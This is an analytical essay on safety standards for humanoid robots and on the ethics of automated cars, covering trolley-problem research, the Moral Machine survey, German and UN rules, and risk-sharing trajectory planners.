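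*IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards* (Oitzman, 2025) reports that the study group, which had more than 60 members and worked for over a year, found that existing standards do not fit humanoid robots. ISO/TS 15066 is for robots that are fixed to the ground, run on tracks or stand on stable bases. ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, includes an instruction to minimise the risk of overturning, but the tests it cites are for wheelchairs. It does not cover machines that balance themselves or take steps.

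For force limiting, the group considers the right contact limits for a humanoid completely unknown. For separation monitoring, it sketches a zone around the robot with a radius equal to the robot's height, adjusted for its direction of movement. If someone came near the zone, the robot would plant both feet and stand practically still. The group offers this only as an illustration. With such a zone, an average humanoid would need a clear circle more than three metres across, which few corridors or shop aisles could provide.

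Prather and Keller's report also ranks what a robot might do in an emergency stop. At the lowest level, it cuts power immediately. Above that, it applies brakes or curls up to make itself smaller. A more capable robot looks at its surroundings, then plans and carries out a move to a safe state. At the highest level, the robot always moves so that a failure would endanger nobody, for example by holding a pose from which it would collapse away from a nearby person.

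A robot has to locate a person to fall away from her, and in a crowd that may mean falling towards somebody else. The emergency stop is supposed to work without judgement, but in a humanoid it can require a choice about whom to put at risk, made with whatever power and sensors remain available.

It is also hard to prove that such a robot is safe. Engineers usually rate a safety function by its probability of dangerous failure per hour, but a humanoid can fall over with every component working, because of a wet floor, an awkward load or a push. The study group therefore recommends measuring how often a robot succeeds at specific tasks under specific disturbances. It concedes that the possible combinations far outnumber the tests anyone could write, and that good test results may not carry over to real work. The risk is even harder to assess when the robot uses a learned balance controller.

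Someone who favours physical limits can reply that nobody has to build a machine that falls over. Some humanoids already have wheeled bases, and a wide, heavy base keeps a robot upright without power. Designers can also lower the centre of gravity, soften the surfaces or fit airbags. This reply works well for a warehouse with level floors but less well for a house with stairs, and robots that can use buildings designed for people are a large part of what manufacturers promise.

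ISO is drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that have to balance actively. In June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft open for consultation (stage 30.20), so it still had to pass later stages before publication. According to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, a project to adopt it as a European standard began in January 2026. Aaron Prather, who led the IEEE study group, estimated in September 2025 that work on humanoid standards would take another 18 to 36 months, or until some time between March 2027 and September 2028.

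Even then, ISO 25785-1 will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. For other places, the draft's summary refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482, which the study group found does not deal with balancing robots. On present plans, neither standard would properly cover a two-legged robot in a shop or a care home.

### Cars at harmless speeds

A car could follow the separation rule only by giving up most of its usefulness. A pedestrian one metre from the path of an automated car, walking at 1.6 m/s, could be in front of it in 0.63 seconds. If the car takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 m/s², it can stop in that time only if it is travelling at about 8 km/h or less. On a street with busy pavements, it would have to drive that slowly for most of the journey. Force limits are no more practical, since a car moving at walking pace can still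 knock someone down and run them over.

Legislators have therefore asked drivers for due care rather than guaranteed separation. In effect, they accept some injuries in return for faster travel. Physical limits still help on roads, as when a city lowers its speed limit or puts a barrier between a cycle lane and the traffic. But any practical speed limit still leaves most driving decisions to the car.

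### Who sets the limits and who bears the remaining risk

Even where physical limits work, they involve ethical choices. ISO/TS 15066 allows a robot to press on a worker up to roughly the point of pain, accepts a slower production line to protect her, and sets how fast she is assumed to walk. It seems better for people to settle such questions in advance than to leave them to a learned policy, because a written limit is the same for everyone and critics can dispute it, although they have to buy the standard first. Part 2 of ISO 10218, for example, costs 227 Swiss francs.

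In its introduction to the 2025 standard, ISO says the standard is relevant to manufacturers, installers, and health and safety bodies, and may also affect others, including employers, maintenance firms, and employees, for whom it gives trade unions as the example. ISO says all these groups could take part in the drafting. OEM Magazine reports that the revision took nearly eight years and involved hundreds of experts. A large manufacturer can pay an engineer to attend meetings for that long, but few unions could easily do the same, so the groups probably did not have equal influence.

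ISO's list does not include members of the public. That omission suits a standard for workplaces that exclude them, but it would be a poor precedent for machines in shops and streets. Prather and Keller mention one ISO technical report that focuses on bystanders, ISO 4448-1. It covers robots in public areas and introduces a "shy distance", the minimum distance a robot should try to keep from people who are inattentive, uninvolved, unprotected and untrained.

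*Humanoid Factors* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) argues that technical safety guarantees are not enough for humanoids, because people treat them as social agents. It says regulators also need to ask whether a robot should act at all, and on whose authority. The paper is right that physically harmless contact can still be wrong. A care robot that obeys every force limit could keep a confused patient from leaving her room. But this is a reason to add to the physical limits rather than replace them, because social competence would not make up for a robot falling on her.

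Prather and Keller observe that until dedicated standards exist, each manufacturer must prove on its own that its robots are safe enough. They still recommend that companies keep gaining experience with humanoids around people, and say that a lack of standards should not block adoption entirely. Oitzman is stricter and expects that companies will be unable to deploy humanoids safely to work with people until the new standards are ratified. Trials with trained staff can be fair if the staff know that the robot may topple and can refuse to work beside it, much as Ace's opponents could stop playing. Customers in a shop would have no such agreement, so the manufacturer and the shop would decide how much risk to impose on them.

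## Unavoidable collisions and the choice of whom to harm

A car travelling at a useful speed sometimes cannot stop in time, and there may be people in every path it could still take. In a dilemma case, every available action harms someone and the system must choose whom. As Hölzer (2025) observes in *Enter Technico*, the literature on the ethics of automated cars concentrates on these cases, usually under the name "trolley cases".

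### From the trolley to the car

The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967, in an article about abortion. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and its driver can steer it onto another track, where it will kill one person. Foot compared the driver with a judge who could prevent deadly riots by having an innocent man executed. Each would sacrifice one life to save several, yet it seems that only the driver is permitted to do so.

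One explanation is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it can be permissible to cause harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, but not to use the harm as a means. The judge needs the man to die, whereas the driver would be relieved if the person on the other track jumped clear. Foot preferred another explanation, that our duties not to harm people are stricter than our duties to help them. The judge would break a duty not to kill in order to help others, but the driver will kill someone whichever way he goes, so he may choose the track where he kills fewer people.

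In 1985 Judith Jarvis Thomson replaced the driver with a bystander who can throw a switch. The bystander kills nobody by standing still, so on Foot's account she should leave the switch alone, but Thomson thought she may throw it. Thomson also thought it wrong to push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, though this would also kill one person and save five. The trolley problem is to explain why these cases differ. Most people share Thomson's reactions. In one study that Hölzer cites, about 90% accepted throwing the switch and about 10% accepted the push. Philosophers still disagree about the explanation, and in 2008 Thomson withdrew her judgement about the switch. She argued that a bystander who would not turn the trolley on herself may not turn it on somebody else.

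The argument for applying this to cars starts from the claim that some collisions are unavoidable. In some of them, the car can still tell its options apart and affect who gets hurt. Its response depends on choices its designers made beforehand, so they must decide whom it should harm. If they ignore the question, the car will still hit one person and spare another.

Paulo and Kirchmair (2025), in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, also describe a counterpart to the footbridge case. The brakes of an empty car fail as it approaches five pedestrians, and the only way to stop it is to send a small automated car with one passenger into its path. They conclude that redirecting a car to avoid greater harm is permissible but that sacrificing the passenger in this way is not. Hölzer replies that they rely on two intuitions that nobody has justified, and that they overestimate what connected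 cars will be able to do.

### Approving of a car and buying one

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys, each with 182 to 451 participants, on what Americans would want from a car in a dilemma case. In the first, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians the sacrifice would save, and averaged only 23% when it would save one.

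Participants were less keen to own a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more people. In the third survey, they imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car on a scale from 1 to 100. The median was 19 for this car and 50 for one that always protected its passengers, though participants still rated the sacrifice as moral. In the fourth survey, participants divided 100 points between algorithms. The one that killed its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but 33 for use in a car they would buy.

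Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because each person does best by riding in a protective car while everyone else rides in a self-sacrificing one. Governments often solve such problems with regulation, such as compulsory vaccination. But participants mostly disapproved of a law requiring the sacrifice, and their median likelihood of buying an automated car fell from 59 without the law to 21 with it. A law could therefore increase deaths by delaying safer cars. Suppose automated cars would prevent 10,000 deaths a year and a self-sacrificing algorithm would prevent 10 more. If the law delayed the cars by one year, the algorithm would take a thousand years to make up for the lives lost.

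The participants earned 25 cents each, did not necessarily represent the American public, and could not have bought such a car in 2015. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the gap might not last. Robotaxis also change the question, because the passenger pays for a ride and the operator decides how the car behaves. Operators still have a commercial reason to protect their customers.

People act differently in a simulator than they say they would in a survey. In the virtual driving study *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, participants could drive off a cliff to avoid hitting people. About half were consistently willing to do so to save one person, and participants in general were willing once the group reached five. But participants were in no real danger, and someone who would sacrifice herself while driving may still object to a car that makes the decision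 for her.

### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected judgements about dilemma cases through a public website in ten languages. Users saw a car that could stay on course or swerve, killing a different group in each case, and clicked on the outcome they found preferable. Each session contained 13 scenarios. The groups had one to five members, drawn from 20 characters that included a baby, an executive, a homeless person and a dog. Over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made about 40 million decisions.

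Because each scenario varied several factors at once, the researchers separated their effects using conjoint analysis, a statistical method. The effect of each factor is the probability of sparing characters with one attribute minus the probability of sparing those with the opposite attribute. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists all nine factors.

| Preference | Difference in probability |
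|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 |
| Young over old | 0.49 |
| People crossing legally over people crossing illegally | 0.35 |
| Higher social status over lower | 0.35 |
| Fit over unfit | 0.16 |
| Women over men | 0.12 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 |

One group always died, so a difference of 0.49 means that users spared the young about three times in four.

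Awad and colleagues then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and its users had a much weaker preference for sparing the young and people of higher status. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some countries with French influence. Its users had a stronger preference than the others for sparing women, the young, the fit and people of higher status, and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. Users in countries with more economic inequality favoured people of high status more strongly, and users in richer countries with stronger institutions were less inclined to spare people who crossed illegally.

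The sample is huge but self-selected. Awad and colleagues describe it as close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy population interested in driverless cars. National samples ranged from 101 people to 448,125, so the position of some small countries is uncertain. Hölzer notes that too few Africans took part for an African cluster to emerge. Awad and colleagues say that policymakers should know about these preferences but not treat them as decisive.

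### When people can choose equal treatment

People using the Moral Machine could not answer that age or gender should make no difference. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that this had produced much of the apparent preference for unequal treatment. They surveyed 2,352 people in Britain and the United States. Half had to choose which group to save, and their answers matched those from the Moral Machine. For example, 87.7% chose to save women over men. The other half could also choose to treat both groups equally, and 97.9% of them did so for gender.

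In Bigman and Gray's first survey, 77.3% chose equality on the question about age. But the other two answers described killing one group to save another, while the equality answer did not mention killing. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected to this wording in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), and pointed out that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe the same policy as the equality answer. Bigman and Gray had already run a second survey, of 843 Americans, in which the equality answer was to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell to 61.1% on age but stayed at 92.6% on gender and 84.7% on status. A small majority, 53.1%, preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

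Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from the Moral Machine, which offered users a slider for each factor after they finished their scenarios. Among the 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, the most common position was equality for gender, fitness and social status, but not for age, legality or the number of lives. This was true of status even though the same users had favoured executives over homeless people in the scenarios. Each slider started near the user's earlier answers, so Paulo and colleagues suspect that some people left it there to be consistent. The two methods therefore agree on gender, fitness and status, but do not settle the question of age.

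The survey results on the number of lives are also disputed. According to Paulo and colleagues, 81.6% of participants in the second survey wanted to save the larger group and 17.9% wanted equal treatment. Hölzer thinks they have the two figures the wrong way round, but most participants probably did want to save the larger group. In the first survey, 60% chose to save more people and 39.7% chose equality, and the new wording generally made equality less popular. Awad and colleagues also report that equality was the most frequent answer to every question except the one about saving more lives.

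### Objections to dilemma cases

Many critics think this research starts from a trolley set-up that is unrealistic or too simple. Paulo and colleagues list Nyholm, Himmelreich and the philosopher Jilles Smids among them.

In a trolley case, everyone knows what each option will do. Moral Machine participants were told for certain whether a character was a child or an executive, and whether that character would die. Awad and colleagues concede that this is technologically unrealistic. Suppose instead that a car estimates a 30% chance of killing each of two pedestrians if it brakes, and a 70% chance of killing one bystander if it swerves. The expected number of deaths is 0.6 for braking and 0.7 for swerving, so braking is slightly better, whereas swerving would be better if the deaths were certain. If one of the two detected pedestrians is actually a litter bin, the figure for braking falls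 to 0.3. A preference for saving more people is not enough to determine how the car should handle such estimates, or how it should compare a probable broken leg with a small chance of death. The options are also less clear-cut in practice, because a car that swerves may skid, roll over or hit someone its sensors had not detected.

Nyholm and Smids also object that Foot's driver decides alone and in an instant, while engineers, managers, regulators and customers settle a car's behaviour together over years. Philosophers usually set aside questions of responsibility in trolley cases, but a company cannot set them aside when it designs a car. People who decide in advance also have options the driver lacks. For example, the car in the Moral Machine has lost its brakes, but the carmaker could have fitted a second set. Himmelreich adds that a society whose members disagree needs a political answer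 rather than the moral one that the trolley problem calls for. He would rather study ordinary situations, such as approaching a crosswalk with a poor view.

Dilemma cases are probably very rare as well. Awad and colleagues say the frequency of these cases is extremely hard to estimate, since a driver who dies cannot report one and a survivor may not have noticed it. If one arose every 100 million rides, Waymo, at 500,000 rides a week, would encounter one about every four years. Awad and colleagues argue that we need to agree on an answer however rare the cases are. This holds for a fleet that will eventually drive billions of miles, but rarity still matters for priorities, since an engineer who spends a year on dilemma cases could have spent it on detecting pedestrians at night.

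Paulo and colleagues partially defend the use of unrealistic cases. A philosopher learns little from one reaction to a fanciful story, but if people react differently to two stories that differ in a single respect, that respect probably matters to them. The trolley problem is therefore a reasonable tool for finding out which features count morally, though not for specifying how a car should behave.

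### A planner still ranks outcomes

Designers still have to choose despite these objections. A planner has to produce one trajectory, and when every candidate might injure someone, selecting one means putting some people at risk rather than others. Goodall's formula multiplies the severity of each possible harm by its probability and adds the results, so the ranking of trajectories depends on how severity is scored. If every death counts the same and the probabilities are equal, the car will spare the larger group. A reward function that subtracts a fixed amount per collision might rank hitting a crowd no worse than hitting one person. A car that always brakes in its lane leaves any harm to whoever is in front of it. bidt, a Bavarian research institute, makes a similar point about ordinary driving, where the distance a car keeps from a cyclist already imposes risk on a particular person.

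A learned policy may rank harms in a way that nobody has stated. This seems worse than a stated ranking, because critics cannot dispute an unstated one until tests reveal it. So a weaker form of the argument from the trolley problem to cars still holds, in that designers are answerable for how the car ranks harms even if they never meant it to choose between people.

A planner can rank trajectories without ranking people, and one that cannot tell a child from an adult cannot rank one above the other. Hölzer says that current systems cannot reliably detect age, gender or social status, and cannot always count the people in a group. But a car can still treat people unequally without ranking them. Smaller bodies are harder for sensors to detect, training data may contain too few people from some groups, and developers who test only average performance will miss the difference. A car might therefore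 endanger children more than adults even though nobody gave it a rule about age.

### The German rules and the UN regulation

Germany has gone furthest in writing down how automated cars should handle unavoidable collisions. Its Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving proposed a set of rules for these cars in 2017. As Awad and colleagues summarise them, Rule 7 puts human life above animal life in dilemma cases, and Rule 9 prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age. Rule 9 leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many, but it forbids the parties who create a mobility risk from sacrificing people not involved in it.

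The ban on weighing age goes against one of the strongest preferences among Moral Machine users, and Awad and colleagues predict a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child. But a parent might be just as angry to learn that a car had killed her child because the child was older than someone else, and the Moral Machine did not present the question from that child's side.

The German Act on Autonomous Driving followed in 2021. Hölzer sets out its three requirements for a car's accident-avoidance system:

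- The system must be designed to avoid and reduce harm.
- If harm to one legal interest or another is unavoidable, it must consider how important they are, and give human life the highest priority.
- If harm to human life is unavoidable either way, it must not weigh the lives further by personal characteristics.

The number of people in a group is not a personal characteristic, so the third requirement does not clearly prohibit a car from sacrificing one person to save five. Paulo and colleagues think the German regulation of dilemma cases is still ambiguous. The requirement also does not cover the child whom the sensors detect late, since no one has weighed her life.

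A United Nations regulation, R157, is more specific. It covers automated lane keeping at level 3, in which the system drives but a person must be ready to take over. The car may swerve to avoid a collision only if swerving is at least as safe as braking for its occupants and other road users, does not cause a collision with anyone else in its path, and does not force another vehicle to brake unmanageably hard. Under these conditions, a car could not do what Thomson's bystander does and hit one person to save five. It seems the car could not swerve its own passenger into a wall either.

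Hölzer wants to make braking the default in all crash scenarios, including those involving level 4 cars such as robotaxis. He argues that braking is the best way to reduce risk until a car can estimate what will happen after it swerves, and that it avoids redirecting harm towards people who obeyed the rules. Hölzer works for Mercedes-Benz on the ethics of automated driving, though he wrote the article as a doctoral candidate. A simple default would suit a carmaker, but his argument from uncertainty is still sound.

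His appeal to traffic rules is weaker. He says dilemma cases mostly arise because someone has acted unlawfully, and that it is questionable to shift the harm onto law-abiding people. But the person in the road may be a child who ran after a ball, or someone in a place with no crosswalk for a kilometre. Staying on course also has little public support in itself, and was the weakest of the Moral Machine's nine preferences. Braking is a good default because it usually does the least harm, so a car should do something else when it can reliably do less harm that way. Goodall thinks it often could at highway speeds, by braking and swerving together.

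### Whether public opinion should count

Surveys measure people's preferences, which are not necessarily right. Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The results might have revealed a racial bias, but they would not have shown that anyone wants cars that discriminate by race, let alone that anyone should build them.

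Awad and colleagues argue for consulting the public because even a solution that ethicists agreed on would be useless if citizens rejected it and refused to use the cars. However, this reasoning gives more influence to customers, who can decline to buy a car, than to pedestrians, who have to cross the street with whatever cars are on it. Bonnefon's participants wanted to buy cars that protected their own passengers, so a company that followed its customers' preferences would shift risk onto people outside the car.

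Paulo and Kirchmair have a better reason. They think questions of justice in traffic need broad public debate, and that neither ethical theory nor majority opinion can settle them alone. As Hölzer describes it, they adapt a method that Julian Savulescu and two colleagues call collective reflective equilibrium in practice. Researchers first screen survey results for bias, for instance by checking whether offering an equality option changes them, and then compare the results with moral theories that philosophers take seriously. A policy has more support the better it fits both the results and the theories. Where the outcome is unclear, Paulo and Kirchmair use human rights as a tie-breaker.

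The surveys disagree about whether age should count. Kantian ethics forbids distinctions based on personal features, while a utilitarian might favour the young because they have more life ahead. The human right to equality resolves this conflict because it rules out counting age, which is also the German position.

Hölzer finds the proposal promising but incomplete. The method does not specify how much weight to give opinion relative to theory, and it adds the two together, whereas a true reflective equilibrium would revise each in light of the other. Appealing to human rights may only repeat a conclusion that some of the theories had already reached, and human rights can rule out a policy without showing which of the rest is right.

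The number of lives at stake illustrates that last difficulty. Most people want a car to save the larger group, and utilitarians agree. Foot would let a driver do so, but Thomson, in her later work, would not let a bystander do so, and the one person has as much right to life as each of the five. No tie-breaker settles this, so a legislature would have to decide it openly. The public has a claim to take part because its members will bear the risk. For level 3 cars, R157 in effect already rules out turning the car towards the one person.

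## Distributing risk among road users

Automated cars constantly choose how close to pass people, though they rarely have to choose whom to hit. Suppose one is driving between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving towards the cyclist makes the car more likely to hit her, and she would probably suffer far worse injuries than the car's passenger. Moving towards the truck raises the passenger's risk, because the truck is much heavier than the car. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) uses this example to introduce the problem of distributing risk. Driving exactly in the middle does not avoid the problem, because it also gives each person a particular share of the risk.

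Following distance also affects how risk is distributed. If a van brakes suddenly, a car close behind it has to brake hard, which endangers a motorcyclist following the car. Braking more gently would protect the motorcyclist but put the people in the van at greater risk. A longer gap would have protected all of them, though the car's passenger would have arrived slightly later.

The ethics of risk asks who may expose whom to how much danger, and for what benefit. It cannot demand zero risk, because a car that imposed none would never set off. In 2020 an expert group of the European Commission published 20 recommendations on automated driving, and treated dilemma cases as an extreme form of risk management. By Geisslinger's account, four of them bear directly on how a car makes decisions:

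- Recommendation 5 asks developers to redress inequalities in vulnerability among road users.
- Recommendation 6 asks them to manage dilemmas through shared ethical principles for distributing risk.
- Recommendation 8 calls for user choice and for forms of consent that go beyond "take it or leave it".
- Recommendation 18 calls for a fair system of moral and legal blame.

EU legislation of August 2022 also prohibits fully automated vehicles from prioritizing the protection of people inside them over that of people outside.

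### Five rules for sharing risk

Each person's risk is R = p × H, where p is the probability of a collision and H is the harm it would do to that person, from 0 for no injury to 1 for the worst injury. Suppose the car can take one of two trajectories. Trajectory A gives the passenger a risk of 0.002 and the cyclist a risk of 0.010. Trajectory B passes further from the cyclist and gives each of them a risk of 0.007. These risks are far higher than in ordinary driving, but they are easier to compare.

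| Rule | What it compares | A | B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least total risk | sum of the risks | 0.012 | 0.014 | A |
| Equality | difference between the risks | 0.008 | 0 | B |
| Protection of the worst off | highest individual risk | 0.010 | 0.007 | B |
| Ceiling on acceptable risk, set at 0.008 | whether anyone exceeds it | yes | no | B |

The fifth rule, responsibility, gives less weight to the risk to whoever created the danger. If the cyclist had ridden through a red light and the rule halved the weight of her risk, the totals would be 0.007 for A and 0.0105 for B, which strengthens the case for A. If nobody has done anything wrong, this rule may make no difference.

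Geisslinger shows that three of these rules give strange results when used alone. A vehicle that minimizes total risk would choose a 50% chance of the worst harm for one person over a 50% chance of moderate harm (0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1) for each of two people. A vehicle that only equalizes risk would choose certain worst harm for two people over a 10% chance of slight harm for one of them, because the first option treats both the same. A vehicle that protects the worst off, considering only the severity of harm, would choose certain harms of 0.6 and 0.5 over an even chance of the worst harm for both people. This last choice is easier to defend, since many people would accept a certain broken leg to avoid an even chance of death, but it would be harder to defend if the chance of death were one in a million.

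### How the planner chooses a trajectory

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp combined all five rules in a working, open-source planner, which they describe in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023). The planner repeats four steps every tenth of a second.

It first generates candidate trajectories for the next two seconds by combining different positions across the road with different target speeds. For each candidate, it estimates the risk to every road user it has detected. A neural network forecasts where each of them will be, as a bell-shaped distribution f around the most likely position. The collision probability is roughly the part of that distribution that falls within the space the car will occupy:

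p ≈ ∫∫ f(x, y) dx dy

The harm model starts from the sudden change of speed in a collision. For road user A, hit by road user B,

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions. Suppose a 1,500 kg car at 50 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist who is riding at 15 km/h and weighs 90 kg with her bicycle. Her speed changes by 33 km/h and the car's by 2 km/h. The model then converts this change into harm:

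H = 1 / (1 + exp(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Geisslinger and colleagues estimated the coefficients from American crash records, separately for people with and without a vehicle around them. c_area depends on where the impact occurs. H is the probability of at least a serious injury, a deliberate choice that avoids ranking death above an injury that limits someone for life. The model also ignores property damage. Each person's risk on a trajectory is the highest value of p × H during the two seconds.

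In the second step, the planner sorts the candidates into four levels: physically impossible, leading to a collision, above the ceiling on acceptable risk, and valid. It considers only candidates from the best level available, so the car may exceed the ceiling only when no candidate is valid. In that case, the planner ignores comfort and progress and considers only risk.

The third step gives each remaining candidate a cost. For n road users, the four parts of the risk cost are

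J_B = (R₁ + … + R_n) / n, the average risk

J_E = the average difference in risk between pairs of road users

J_M = (largest H)^γ, the worst-off term

J_R = r₁R₁ + … + r_nR_n, the responsibility term

The planner combines them as

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B / n) J_R

where each w is a weight. (The 2022 preprint prints J_B in place of J_R at the end, and Geisslinger's thesis corrects it.) The number r is a road user's share of responsibility. It is always less than 1, so the car never completely disregards someone who has broken a rule, and never gains by endangering her. Drivers get a small share just for bringing a heavy vehicle into traffic. In the fourth step, the planner selects the candidate with the lowest total cost, including comfort and progress when valid candidates exist.

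The worst-off term is intended to protect whoever is worst off, but it uses harm rather than risk, so it ignores how likely the harm is. This can reverse the result in the example. Suppose B swings out towards oncoming traffic, and the passenger's risk of 0.007 comes from a 1% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.7. On A, the worst possible collision has a harm of 0.5. The worst-off term now favours A, although A gives the cyclist the highest risk of anyone. The exponent γ reduces the term so that it does not dominate the others. With an illustrative exponent of 10, equal weights of 1 and nobody responsible, the cost is about 0.015 for A and 0.035 for B, so the car takes A and passes closer to the cyclist. Without the worst-off term, the cost would be 0.014 for A and 0.007 for B, and the car would take B.

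IoT World Today's *Ethical Algorithm Developed for Self-Driving Vehicles* quotes Geisslinger saying that the algorithm chooses "from among thousands of possible behaviors" in a fraction of a second. His prototype was slower. It took about 2.7 milliseconds per candidate behavior on one laptop core, or about 37 candidates in a tenth of a second, not counting the time for forecasts. He expects running the calculations in parallel to make it much faster.

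### Results in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated scenes. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the car's own risks were similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but vulnerable road users faced much lower risks under the ethical one.

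In his thesis, Geisslinger repeated the test with weights from a survey and also tried three of the rules separately. The table shows the total harm from all the simulated collisions, on the scale where 1 is the worst harm to one road user. The figures for other traffic are his totals for everyone outside the car minus the harm to vulnerable road users.

| Planner | Automated car | Vulnerable road users | Other traffic | Total |
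|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least total risk | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off term | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |
| Combined rules | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| No risk cost | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |

Most of the benefit came from considering risk at all. Even the selfish planner roughly halved the total, because avoiding a collision usually protects both sides. Combining the rules cut the harm to vulnerable road users by more than half compared with the selfish planner, but increased the harm to the automated car and to other traffic. The least-total rule achieved nearly the same result alone, so the other rules added little. The worst-off term did badly for everyone, including the vulnerable road users it might seem designed to protect.

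These differences are small in absolute terms. The combined and selfish planners differ by 0.33 in total, about a third of one worst-case injury across 2,000 scenes. The difference for vulnerable road users is 1.91, which is more convincing but could still come from a few collisions. Many of the scenes were deliberately dangerous. The other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so Geisslinger left out the responsibility term, and its effect remains unknown.

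The ceiling had a larger effect than the change from selfish to combined rules. Adding a ceiling of 0.00001 to the combined planner reduced total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, with little change in how the groups shared it. In one scene with heavy oncoming traffic, the planner overtook a slow scooter without a ceiling but stayed behind it with one. A stricter ceiling of 0.000001 brought total harm back up to 12.73. Geisslinger suspects this is because the simulated traffic does not react, so a car that slows or stops may get hit.

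He also observes that the selfish and ethical trajectories are hard to tell apart in any single scene. A passenger or police officer would probably not notice a car slightly favouring its occupants, so regulators would need to test many scenes or inspect the weights.

### Risk from another road user's standpoint

Geisslinger and colleagues' planner estimates everyone's risk from what the automated car knows. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) argue that two road users can face different risks from the same possible collision. Their example is an automated car that overtakes a slower vehicle through its blind spot and then cuts in. The manoeuvre may be safe by the automated car's calculations, since it knows its own plan, but the other driver does not know the car is there.

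Tolksdorf and colleagues identify two sources of asymmetry. A collision may injure one side more than the other, and each side may be more or less uncertain about what the other will do. They say the earlier planner accounts for neither. They are right about uncertainty but seem wrong about injuries, because the planner's harm model scores the cyclist and the passenger separately.

Their own planner calculates two risks for each pair, one from the car's standpoint and one from the other road user's. It can then minimise the average of the car's own risks (egoistic), the average of the others' risks (altruistic), or the mean of those two averages (collective). In each case, it also tries to keep the car to its intended path and speed.

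The researchers ran 683 scenes, of which 547 were T-junctions, 71 were merges and 65 came from recordings of an American highway. Software that predicts how other people see an automated car is still at an early stage, so they set other people's uncertainty about the car by hand at low, moderate or high. Each scene had seven runs in total, because the egoistic planner ignores this setting and needed only one run.

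Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner reduced the average risk cost for each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's own risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7%. The altruistic planner had the worst overall result, putting the car at much higher risk without consistently reducing the others' risk much further. At one junction, the egoistic planner turned in front of an approaching vehicle, while the other two planners let it pass first. In a merging scene, the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers' uncertainty was low, and slowed down to use a larger gap when that uncertainty was higher.

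The percentages measure costs that the planners calculate, not injuries, so it is not very surprising that a planner designed to lower a cost does so. Tolksdorf and colleagues also assume that, on average, other road users expect the car to do what it plans. A driver who has not seen the car expects nothing of it, so the blind-spot example may be worse than the model suggests. Here too, the other vehicles did not react to the car. Still, the work identifies a risk that the earlier planner did not consider, which is that a driver who doesn't know about a car can steer into it.

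### Who sets the weights

According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, criticise the original planner for taking some ethical principles out of context and combining principles that can oppose each other. The first criticism fits the worst-off term. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that social institutions should work to the advantage of their worst-off members, which is very different from avoiding the most severe possible injury in a two-second manoeuvre. On the second criticism, Geisslinger accepts that the principles conflict and combines them for that reason, but adding them up settles a conflict only if someone can justify the weights.

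In the example, leaving aside the worst-off term and responsibility, the planner chooses A only if the weight on total risk is more than eight times the weight on equality. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the real weights to a future social consensus. As a first step, Geisslinger ran an online survey with nine questions. Each question offered two ways of dividing risk between two anonymous people, with a probability and a degree of harm for each person. The design borrows from Rawls's veil of ignorance, under which people choose rules without knowing their own position.

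The 247 participants whose answers Geisslinger used gave average weights of 53.5% to total risk, 34.7% to the worst-off term and 11.7% to equality. The ratio of total risk to equality is about 4.6, so these weights favour B in the example. The three rules could reproduce all nine answers for 80.6% of participants, compared with about 7% for random answers. But 80% of the participants were men, most were German, and the largest age group was 20 to 30. Individual weights also varied widely, and Geisslinger acknowledges that their average is a compromise and not a consensus.

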